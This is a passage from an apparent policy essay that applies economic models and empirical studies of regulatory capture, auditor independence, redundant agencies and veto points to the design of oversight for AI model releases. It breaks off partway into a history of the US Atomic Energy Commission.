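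If two bodies can draw on the same treasury without asking each other, voters have to make honesty worthwhile for both. When one takes $16.7 million a year, the other could steal the remaining $83.3 million, so voters must leave it a steady income worth that much, which is also $16.7 million a year. Together they cost the public $33.3 million a year. The working-paper version, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), warns that this "common pool" problem can leave voters worse off than no separation at all.

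Finally, suppose the executive decides how much to raise and the legislature decides how to spend it. The executive gains nothing by raising extra money for legislators to pocket, so it raises only $50 million. Legislators spend $40 million on services and keep $10 million. Stealing the full $50 million once would be worth exactly as much to them as keeping $10 million a year. The rent is half what it was under a single ruler because the legislators, who would gain from a bigger budget, can't raise one.

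The weakest assumption is that the two bodies stay in conflict. If legislators offered the executive a share of the surplus, the executive would raise the full $100 million and the two would act like a single ruler. Requiring a regulator and an evaluator to agree before a model's release would similarly offer little protection if both hoped to work for the developer. The common-pool result has a rough counterpart in AI oversight when either of two agencies can approve a release alone, because the developer needs to persuade only the more lenient one.

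### Splitting what regulators know

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a government, a firm with secrets and one or more self-interested regulators who can discover them. A regulator who learns something damaging can either report it or offer to hide it in return for a favour from the firm. To get honest reports, the government has to reward the regulator at least as much as the firm would pay for silence, so it wants that payment to be low.

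Suppose a developer's model has two faults. Hiding both saves the developer $20 million, because the release goes ahead on time. If either fault comes out, the release is delayed, and hiding the other saves only $4 million. A regulator who has found both faults can demand up to $20 million to stay silent, and the government must offer at least as much for an honest report. Suppose instead that two regulators find one fault each, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator who wants to be sure that the developer will accept can ask for only $4 million, since the other fault may already be public. The government can then keep both regulators honest for about $8 million.

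The result in this example depends on three conditions. First, the two regulators must not collude, because if they share their findings they can bargain as one and demand the full $20 million. Second, they must make only safe demands, meaning ones the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator might ask for $15 million and gamble that the other fault stays hidden. Third, the government must pay for findings, which public agencies seldom do for their own inspectors.

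De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer to offer regulators the prospect of a lucrative job rather than a secret payment, because a job is public and shows that the firm rewards leniency. This weakens the case for splitting information between regulators, since a firm must negotiate a bribe with each one, but its reputation for hiring lenient regulators reaches all of them at once. De Chiara and Schwarz nevertheless find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than allowing or forbidding them depending on what the regulator reported.

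Regulators can also divide their work by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a firm that may cause an accident and the officials who monitor it. The firm first decides whether to take care. A monitor may then inspect it, and after an accident a monitor may investigate whether it took care. Care costs the firm ψ and lowers the probability of an accident by Δπ. An accident does damage D to other people, so society gains from care whenever D is at least ψ/Δπ. If care costs $1 million and lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point, it is worthwhile once the damage would reach $100 million. The firm may still not take care, because the law limits what it has to pay after an accident.

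When one official both monitors a firm's safety and investigates its accidents, the firm can spread its bribe over more occasions, and small payments are easier to hide than large ones. When two officials split these jobs, the first risks having the second uncover both the firm's carelessness and the bribe. Hiriart and colleagues find that separation makes capture harder and investigations after accidents more frequent. They cite as an example Canada's decision to move aviation accident investigation out of the transport department, which also set the safety standards. They question an American decision to combine two safety offices in the Department of Energy.

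All this assumes that somebody notices the accident and can trace it to the firm. If attackers disable a water utility with the help of a published AI model, investigators may never learn which one they used, and an inspector who ignored its faults has little to fear. The firm in the formal model also has limited hidden money for bribes, whereas a frontier developer can offer a great deal.

Other economists have found drawbacks to separation. Hiriart and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe without considering the others, so the total becomes excessive. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that a second regulator reduces the firm's rent but also makes production less efficient. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, conclude that separation is more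 valuable in developing countries, but that the conditions that make it so also make it more expensive to set up. A new AI regulator with few experts may have the same difficulty, since it would be especially vulnerable to capture but hard to split into two agencies.

### Checks that make officials cheaper to buy

Voters sometimes choose to weaken checks on politicians, although they would seem to gain from any check that reduces what politicians can take. In December 1999, 72% of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that gave President Hugo Chávez more power, and voters in Ecuador and Bolivia later approved similar ones. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers a model in which poor voters knowingly remove checks.

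The model's players are a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislator. Citizens first vote on whether the constitution will contain checks, and then elect the politicians. Everyone then learns whether the rich have managed to organise, which they do with probability *q*. If they have, they offer bribes. The president then sets taxes and payments to the poor. Under a constitution with checks, the legislator can redirect whatever the politicians were going to keep for themselves.

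A president without checks taxes as much as he can, keeps the amount he wants and gives the rest to the poor, because he comes from that group and cares somewhat about it. The rich can't profitably bribe him, as he already has the division he likes best. A president subject to checks keeps nothing, since the legislator would take anything he tried to keep, so all the money goes to the poor unless the rich are organised. If they are, a modest bribe can persuade him to cut the payments to the poor, because he values his first dollar highly when he gets nothing from office.

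Write *T* for the most that taxes can raise and *R* for what a president without checks would keep. If politicians care enough about money, the rich can bribe a checked president to give the poor none of it. The poor then lose *qT* on average with checks and *R* for certain without them, so they prefer to abolish checks when

*q* > *R*/*T*.

With *T* at 100 and *R* at 30, the poor abolish the checks once the chance of bribery, *q*, exceeds 30%. If an incorruptible judge can prevent half of all bribery, the chance of a successful bribe falls to *q*/2, and the poor keep the checks until *q* reaches 60%. The rich can also harm themselves by organising too well, because once *q* passes the threshold, voters remove the checks and the rich lose the influence they had.

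The evidence from Latin America fits the model only loosely. Presidents in all three countries argued that a wealthy oligarchy controlled the legislature, but Acemoglu and colleagues concede that none of them said in speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) suggest another explanation, that voters loosen checks when presidents persuade them that radical reform is necessary. Some of those presidents favoured markets and others opposed them, which is harder to explain by redistribution to the poor.

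The weakest assumption is that taxes only move money around. Each dollar the rich save in tax is a dollar less for the president and the poor, so the rich and an unchecked president have nothing to gain by trading. If taxes also destroyed some wealth, cutting them would create a surplus that the rich could share with the president. A developer's dealings with a regulator are probably closer to this second case. An early release could be worth billions to the company and harm the official very little, so even a powerful official with no checks could be open to offers.

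The point about poorly rewarded officials applies more easily. An evaluator with low pay and no authority may find a developer's offer hard to refuse. Paying evaluators more would make their cooperation more expensive, but a frontier developer could probably still afford it.

### A second agency that leaves the work to the first

Earlier studies of duplicate agencies took each agency's behaviour as given, so a second one could only help. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that respond to each other. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies, which may disagree with the principal about policy, choose which policy to pursue or how hard to work. A second agency can help a principal whose agencies don't share its aims, but it can also lead each agency to rely on the other's effort. Oversight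 can then fail even if nobody bribes an agency, because an agency that relies on the other may stop looking for problems.

The following numbers, again invented, illustrate the reasoning. An agency that examines a model properly has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous fault. It values finding the fault at 10 and the effort of looking at 5. Working alone, it looks, because the expected benefit of 8 exceeds the effort of 5. If a second agency is certain to look as well, the first agency's effort raises the chance of finding the fault from 80% to 96%. That increase is worth only 1.6, which is less than 5, so the first agency does nothing.

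One agency might then do all the work while the other does none, which protects the public no better than a single agency would. The outcome can be worse if neither can tell whether the other is working, because each may then examine only some of the models. In equilibrium, each examines about 47% of them, and together they find only about 61% of the faults, compared with 80% for a single agency.

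This depends on each agency caring whether the fault is found but not who finds it. If each wants credit for finding the fault, or fears blame for missing one that its rival caught, adding a second agency may make the first work harder. A government could encourage this by publishing which agency found each fault, at least after the developer has fixed it.

Review can also push the party under review towards the wrong kind of work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency that writes rules and an overseer that can only veto them. The agency can improve a rule through several kinds of effort, but the overseer sees only some of them. Oversight can still improve the rules, but the agency puts too much work into the kinds of effort the overseer sees and too little into the rest. A developer that needs approval could respond in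 the same way, for example by producing long reports and good scores on familiar tests while doing less of the slow search for failures nobody has thought to test for. The distortion shrinks as the reviewer becomes able to observe more of the work.

### Veto points and the status quo

Political scientists often begin by asking what it takes to change a policy. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy, which corresponds to a veto point in the sense used earlier. He argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

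The central idea is the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one. For example, permitted AI risk might be measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the present limit at 8. Three bodies must agree to a new limit, and their ideal limits are 2, 4 and 6. Each supports any limit closer to its ideal than 8 is. The body at 6 would accept only limits between 4 and 8. The other two would accept all of these, so the winset runs from 4 to 8. The table shows what happens when one more body gets a veto.

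| Ideal limit of the added body | Limits it prefers to 8 | Limits all four prefer to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 |
| 9 | 8 to 10 | None |

The body at 5 makes no difference because its ideal lies between those of existing members. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), also by Tsebelis, calls such a player absorbed. The number of bodies is therefore a poor measure of how much they constrain a decision. Ten agencies that agree may be no harder to satisfy than one, but a single dissenter can make change impossible.

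The order of moves also matters. If the body at 2 can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a limit just above 4, and the body at 6 will accept. If the body at 6 makes the offer, it will propose 6. A developer seeking approval has a similar advantage because it chooses which version of its model to submit and can offer one only just safe enough to pass.

Tsebelis argues that extra vetoes make policy more stable, which is good for people who like the current policy and bad for people who dislike it. Extra vetoes therefore make a model's release more likely when release is the default and less likely when approval is required. Suppose three bodies review a model and, under either rule, each independently has a 70% chance of concluding that it should not be released. If the developer may release the model unless all three agree to stop it, it is released about 66% of the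 time (1 − 0.7³). If all three must approve, it is released less than 3% of the time (0.3³).

A legislature's veto points can also free a regulator from control. Suppose three legislative bodies with vetoes prefer limits of 2, 4 and 6. A regulator can read a vague statute as setting any limit from 2 to 6 without being overruled, because any change would make at least one body worse off. If only the bodies at 2 and 4 existed, they would agree to overrule a regulator that chose 6. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain how the US Supreme Court could act on school segregation while Congress did not. Dividing power among legislators can therefore make it easier for an AI regulator to override them.

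The theory has some historical support. European governments generally decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 let them pass many laws by qualified majority. Hundreds of laws followed, and Tsebelis credits the change in voting rules with completing the single market within five years. But governments may have accepted majority voting because they already wanted that market, so it is unclear how much the change itself contributed.

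Tsebelis mostly leaves out time, a serious omission for AI. He acknowledges that the British House of Lords, which can delay many bills but not veto them, has killed some by holding them up until an election. A regulator that could delay an AI model's release for sixty days but not block it might win concessions from a developer racing a competitor. The simple version of Tsebelis's theory also leaves out trades, in which one body gives way on AI in exchange for support on something else.

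### Faults that every reviewer misses

Reviewers can be honest, hard-working and powerful and still all fail at once because they depend on the same thing. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, three evaluators who run the same test will all miss any fault it can't detect.

A short formula shows how much it matters. Suppose that with probability *c* something shared makes all *n* reviewers miss a fault. The rest of the time, which has probability 1 − *c*, each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q* (a new use of the letter, unrelated to bribery). All of them then miss it with probability *qⁿ*. Adding the two cases gives the probability that nobody finds the fault:

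*c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ*.

The table below holds each reviewer's total miss rate at 20%, so every reviewer is equally good when working alone and only the rate of shared failures, *c*, varies. A single reviewer's miss rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, so *q* has to equal (0.2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With no shared failures, *q* is 0.2. When *c* is 0.05, *q* falls to about 0.158.

| Number of reviewers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.10 | *c* = 0.20 |
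|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20% |

Without shared failures, each new reviewer catches four-fifths of what the earlier reviewers missed. When *c* is 0.05, adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 5%. In the last column, every miss has a shared cause, so five reviewers miss as much as one.

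The best way to spend money on oversight therefore changes as reviewers are added. With three reviewers and *c* at 0.05, hiring a fourth lowers the joint miss rate from 5.4% to about 5.1%, while halving *c* lowers it to about 3.1%. A government with three similar evaluators would do better to pay one of them to develop its own tests than to hire another that uses the existing ones.

Measuring *c* is hard. Suppose a government plants 100 known faults in test models and gives the models to two reviewers. If the reviewers are independent, about four faults should get past both of them. If *c* is 0.05, about seven should. But seven or more would also get past two independent reviewers roughly one time in ten, so the government would need several hundred planted faults to tell the two cases apart reliably. Planted faults may also be a poor sample of real ones, since they can't include dangers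 that nobody has imagined.

The formula assumes that a shared failure affects every overseer. In practice, two evaluators might use the same test while a third uses another, and the real figure would then depend on which evaluators share which tests. Which dependencies exist among AI overseers is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

### Safe models blocked by mistake

Finding a fault makes the public safer only if somebody acts on it. The simplest way to ensure this is to let any reviewer block a release, but reviewers can also mistakenly block safe releases. In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont draws on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to distinguish between taking a bad decision and rejecting a good one, and asks how to organise decision-makers when both errors are possible.

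Suppose each of three independent reviewers misses 20% of unsafe models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can block a release, a safe model gets through only if all three approve it. That happens about 73% of the time (0.9³), so the reviewers block about 27% of safe models. The table compares this rule with stricter requirements for blocking.

| Who must object to block a release | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
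|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If release is the default and each reviewer can veto a decision to stop it, a model is blocked only when all three reviewers object. Nearly half of unsafe models are then released, even though each reviewer correctly identifies 80% of them. Adding reviewers under this rule makes the public less safe than relying on one.

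How much the wrongful blocks matter depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. If developers submit 100 models, five of them unsafe, a single reviewer releases about one unsafe model and blocks nine or ten safe ones. Three reviewers who each hold a veto release almost no unsafe models but block about 26 safe ones. The two extra reviewers therefore prevent about one unsafe release and add about 16 wrongful blocks. This may be worthwhile if the unsafe model could disable a city's water supply, but not if it would mostly produce spam. A block also does less harm when the developer can answer the objection and resubmit within a few weeks.

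Shared failures make the trade-off worse. If *c* is 0.05 and false alarms remain independent, three reviewers who each hold a veto still block 27% of safe models but now miss 5.4% of unsafe ones. If the reviewers' false alarms also have shared causes, they will block fewer than 27%, because they will tend to object to the same safe models.

Letting any two of three reviewers block a release leads to fewer unsafe approvals and fewer mistaken blocks than relying on a single reviewer, but it can discard a warning from the only reviewer who found the fault. If two reviewers rely on the developer's own tests and the third builds its own, the third may be right in exactly the cases where the others disagree with it. A compromise would let one reviewer delay a release briefly while the others examine its evidence, but require two to block the release permanently.

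## Experiments and natural experiments on reviewers

Those examples use invented error rates. To measure a real reviewer's errors, researchers need an independent way of finding the right answer. To explain the errors, they also need to compare reviewers who differ in only one respect. Few settings offer both. Economists and legal scholars have come closest by studying factory pollution, bank examinations, securities lawsuits and the accounts of Brazilian towns.

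### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An outside firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator, but the plant chooses the firm and pays it. Gujarat's High Court, which created the scheme, tried to limit this conflict of interest. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for filing false reports.

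Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants lose their power over their auditors. Regulators, auditors and plants had all told them that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

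The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for the audit in two industrial regions, and about half of them spent two years under a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

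Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with a second reading in both groups. The table shows the share of readings for particles in chimney smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A dishonest auditor might invent a number in this range because the plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

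| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors passed 93% of plants on this pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

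Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. For one measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit, so a fifth of one is substantial. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

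Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest audit put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

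The experiment did not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody checks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a lenient firm keeps winning business even when its work is occasionally checked. A higher fee without checks pays the auditor more without giving it a reason to report accurately.

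Two comparisons give hints about the separate effects, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system when one of their readings at such a plant had recently been re-measured. The experiment gives good reason to change how auditors are chosen, paid and checked all at once, but it doesn't show that a central fund alone would make them honest.

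The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. Gujarat later adopted key parts of the system across the state, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, the research centre that Duflo directs. Two years may be too short to see how people adapt, though, and Duflo and colleagues mention that the engineers who check the auditors might eventually collude with them.

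### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision gives two reviewers equal standing, whereas in Gujarat the second reviewer only tested the first. At a state-chartered bank, the state's examiners take turns with federal ones, from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares state and federal examiners' ratings of the same bank, so a gap between them can't arise just because state examiners see sounder banks. The two examiners alternate on a schedule the law fixes in advance, so neither they nor the bank can arrange for the more lenient one to come in a bad year. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, examined every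 12 or 18 months between 1996 and 2010. The main analysis left out banks with the two worst ratings, but one of the researchers told the newspaper that including them did not change the results.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners undid some of this by upgrading more often. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues reported that banks under federal examiners also declared more bad loans, held more capital for their size and earned lower returns. Loans are unlikely to go bad every time a federal examiner arrives, so the banks were probably reporting losses they would otherwise have left off their books.

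The stricter examiner could still be wrong. The 2012 draft found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision, and a 2013 draft by Agarwal and colleagues found that leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe trouble there later. This suggests that the federal examiners were often right, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, which relies on a rotation that assigns examiners to a bank at fixed times. Lenient examiners are not assigned to states at random, so a local recession could both make state examiners reluctant to punish banks and push those banks towards failure.

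The design also measures the gap much better than it explains it. The 2012 draft attributed some of the leniency to industry capture and differences in staff. The 2013 draft attributed it to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in money and personnel, and found no support for corruption, including the promise of industry jobs, as an explanation. State and federal examiners differ in all these ways at once, much as Gujarat's new auditors did.

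Taking turns lets each examiner revise the other's judgment a year or so later. This is a weaker check than a veto, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency between examiners delays corrective action and makes banks' operations more variable. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study strictness in the global financial crisis, on the reasoning that a bank whose first examiner marked it as troubled would face more scrutiny for the rest of the crisis. If that is right, similar banks could have been treated quite differently depending on whose turn it was when the crisis began.

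### Regulators who leave for industry

Hoping for an industry job could make a regulator either more lenient or stricter. People often suspect that such a regulator will go easy on the industry, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. But an employer might also want someone who knows the rules thoroughly and has won difficult cases, and an official who wants to impress that employer should be strict.

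deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, compared these two predictions using lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. They call the lenient prediction "rent seeking" and the strict one "human capital". Their data cover the careers of 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

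IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows* quotes three measures of strictness from an early version of the study. When the SEC's lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the SEC, the SEC recovered a larger share of investors' losses, criminal proceedings followed more often, and the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant more often. The published version also favours the human capital prediction overall, but reports some evidence of rent seeking.

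The study has several limits. Accounting Today's *SEC Revolving Door Not a Problem, Study Finds* reports the researchers' warning that their results apply only to average outcomes, so a few lawyers could have traded leniency for jobs without changing the average much. Careers were also not randomly assigned, and talented lawyers may both win larger penalties and receive more job offers, even if the prospect of a job never affects their work. The sample would also omit any case that a lawyer dropped as a favour to the company before the SEC sued. Hayes (2015), in a published discussion of the study, examined how it measured the lawyers' incentives and the SEC's oversight. The incentives are especially hard to measure because records show which job a lawyer took, not which one she hoped for.

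Former officials may also be useful to companies after they leave. SEC staff regularly write to companies with questions about their financial filings, and some companies then have to amend the filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending a filing after such a letter. If half of the other companies amended theirs, about 40% of the companies that used former SEC lawyers would have done so. The shares of companies that used former SEC lawyers also did 3.9 percentage points better afterwards.

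The effect came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently, and the researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with former colleagues helped. But someone who wrote these letters last year may also know better which answers satisfy the staff. Companies with good answers may also be more willing to pay for an expensive lawyer. By contrast, IR Magazine reports that the early version of the deHaan study found no advantage in enforcement matters for firms that hired many former SEC lawyers. This may be because a lawsuit goes before a judge, whereas an exchange of letters depends much more on the staff.

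In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on SEC staff inconclusive. That seems fair on the question of whether revolving doors weaken the agency, but the findings don't really contradict each other. A lawyer could be strict while she works for the SEC, then use her contacts there to help a client after she leaves. If so, banning industry jobs would prevent the later problem but remove a reason to work hard at the agency. Barring former officials from contacting their old colleagues for a year or two would address the same problem with a much smaller downside.

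It also matters who the future employer is. The early version of the deHaan study found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had been stricter. Such firms sell their skill at fighting the SEC to many clients, so a tough record is good advertising. A company that hires the inspector of its own factory may value her for different reasons. The SEC findings therefore provide little evidence about reviewers whose most likely future employer is the company they review.

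### Voters and courts after an audit

An accurate finding changes little unless somebody acts on it. In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller (CGU) began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors went through the accounts and checked, for example, whether a school the town had paid for existed. The CGU then published its findings and sent them to prosecutors. It could not remove or punish a mayor, but voters and courts could, so researchers can compare voters with courts.

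The lottery also determined whether a town's voters saw the findings before they voted. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for a second term in October 2004. The CGU audited 205 of them before the election and 168 afterwards. On average, an early audit lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by an estimated 3.6 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the average effect may well have been zero.

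The average combines opposite reactions, because voters seem to have expected some corruption. About 53% of eligible mayors won reelection where an early audit found no corruption, but only about 20% did where it found three violations. In towns with late audits, the rate stayed near 40% however much corruption the auditors eventually found. Ferraz and Finan estimate that publishing two violations before the election lowered a mayor's chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points, and publishing three lowered it by almost 14.

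Those estimates leave out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. When Ferraz and Finan include them and assume that each violation has the same effect, the estimated effect per violation is only about half as large and no longer statistically significant. When they let the effect level off, they still find a loss of about 18 points at three violations. The punishment is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

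Local radio made the reactions stronger. In towns with one station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17 points where local radio could spread the news. The lottery did not assign radio stations, so these towns may have differed in other ways, although the results held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for several such differences.

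Punishing one mayor at the polls doesn't necessarily make later mayors more honest. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns that the lottery had drawn before with towns undergoing their first audit in the same round. The previously audited towns had about 8% less corruption. An audit also made a later police operation against corruption or conviction of a mayor about 20% more likely, but these were rare, so the increase was only about half a percentage point.

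A past audit doesn't make another one more likely, since every town enters the lottery again. But mayors can't be sure how many audits the government will run in future, and those whose towns had been audited may have expected more audits. A 2017 version of the paper supports this reading. Avis and colleagues found that, in towns with an AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%. They found no such effect in towns without local media.

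Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' incentives to separate the fear of voters from the fear of courts. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor cannot run for re-election but can still go to prison. In the estimated model, the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. The model also predicts that raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Elections therefore seem to add to the deterrent, but less than the threat of prosecution does.

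The 72% depends on the model's assumptions as well as the lottery, but other evidence points in the same direction. The effect of audits on legal action was concentrated in towns with their own judicial district, where it reached 35%. *Judicial Presence and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2024) studies how local judges and prosecutors affect waste and corruption. Brazilian states tend to base judges and prosecutors in the largest town of each judicial district. Of two towns with 20,000 people, one may have a court because it is the largest in its district, while the other has none because a neighboring town in its district has 30,000. Avis and colleagues report that corruption is lower in towns where the judiciary is present. The comparison is imperfect because the largest town in an area could have other advantages, such as better-qualified officials.

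Together, the Brazilian studies suggest that legal penalties did more than voters to reduce corruption, even though voters clearly reacted. Voters can vote a mayor out only once every four years, and they cannot punish one who is about to leave office. Courts can act at any time, but they relied on the auditors to find the evidence.

The threat of an audit can also reduce corruption before any audit takes place. Avis and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption by about 20%. This is some of the best evidence for Pettit's claim that people can control officials through a power they have not yet used. In a third experiment, by Benjamin Olken in Indonesia,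 auditors found that 24% of the money for village building projects was missing, and the certainty of an audit reduced this by 8 percentage points. Ferraz and Finan note that central audits worked better in Olken's villages than asking residents to monitor the projects themselves, which is less encouraging for Pettit's hopes about ordinary citizens.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these studies had some way to check the reviewer. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same chimney again within a couple of weeks. In Brazil, auditors could check whether the road on a receipt had been built. A bank's rating is partly a matter of judgment, but if the bank fails two years later, the lenient examiner looks wrong. An evaluator's conclusion that an AI model cannot help anyone attack a water utility is harder to check. A second evaluator may agree because both used the same inadequate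 prompts. If no attack follows, the model may be safe, or nobody may have tried yet.

A government could adopt some of the Gujarat reforms without knowing whether any model was dangerous. It could assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them a flat fee from a common fund. But re-measurement and the accuracy bonus require a known answer to check evaluators' reports against, and Duflo and colleagues argued that the other changes would be weak without some form of checking.

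When a government has no correct answer to check evaluations against, paying evaluators more when they agree could make shared failures more common. An evaluator who tried an unusual test and found a fault that everyone else had missed would lose the bonus, so evaluators would learn to run the standard tests. Paying evaluators to find planted faults would avoid this problem, but only for known kinds of fault.

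The studies also mostly concern dishonesty. Auditors in Gujarat invented numbers, and Brazilian mayors stole money. Past audits in Brazil had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as poor administration with no sign of theft. A developer that hides a bad test result resembles a corrupt mayor, and the same remedies might deter it. But a developer may sincerely believe that its filters work when they don't, and the evidence gives little reason to expect the threat of an audit to help in that case.

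Scale is another difference. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and about 40 audit firms, enough to shuffle the assignments every year and measure the result. There are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested that longer assignments might better suit work like financial auditing, where auditors have to learn a client's books. But an evaluator that stays longer may come to depend more on the developer's good opinion.

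The role of penalties probably carries over best to AI, because it depends less on how easy the danger is to measure. Honest auditors reduced pollution mainly at plants that the regulator was likely to punish, and audits in Brazil led to more legal action mainly where a court was nearby. An AI developer that faces no penalty for ignoring an evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant slightly over the limit. The regulator received more truthful reports about such plants, but on average they polluted as much as before.

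## Case histories from other hazardous industries

Gujarat's regulator had no duty to help the textile mills it inspected, but many regulators of more dangerous industries have had to both promote an industry and keep it safe. Official inquiries have often blamed their failures on that combination, and the usual remedy is to split the agency. The histories of nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation give some idea of what a split changes.

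### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency run by five commissioners, both to encourage private nuclear power and to license the plants. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed reactor designs but could not refuse a licence. In 1956 the panel advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would not endanger the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded the next year by requiring the panel to publish its reports, although the AEC could still ignore them.

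A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor safety from the AEC, describes a more serious case. Engineers had treated the containment building around a reactor as the last barrier against a release of radiation. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that an accident in one of the new, larger plants might breach the building if the emergency cooling failed. Safety now depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested properly. The AEC had planned to test it with an experimental reactor in Idaho, but diverted money from the project to the fast breeder reactor, a new design it favoured, despite complaints from the panel and its own regulatory staff.

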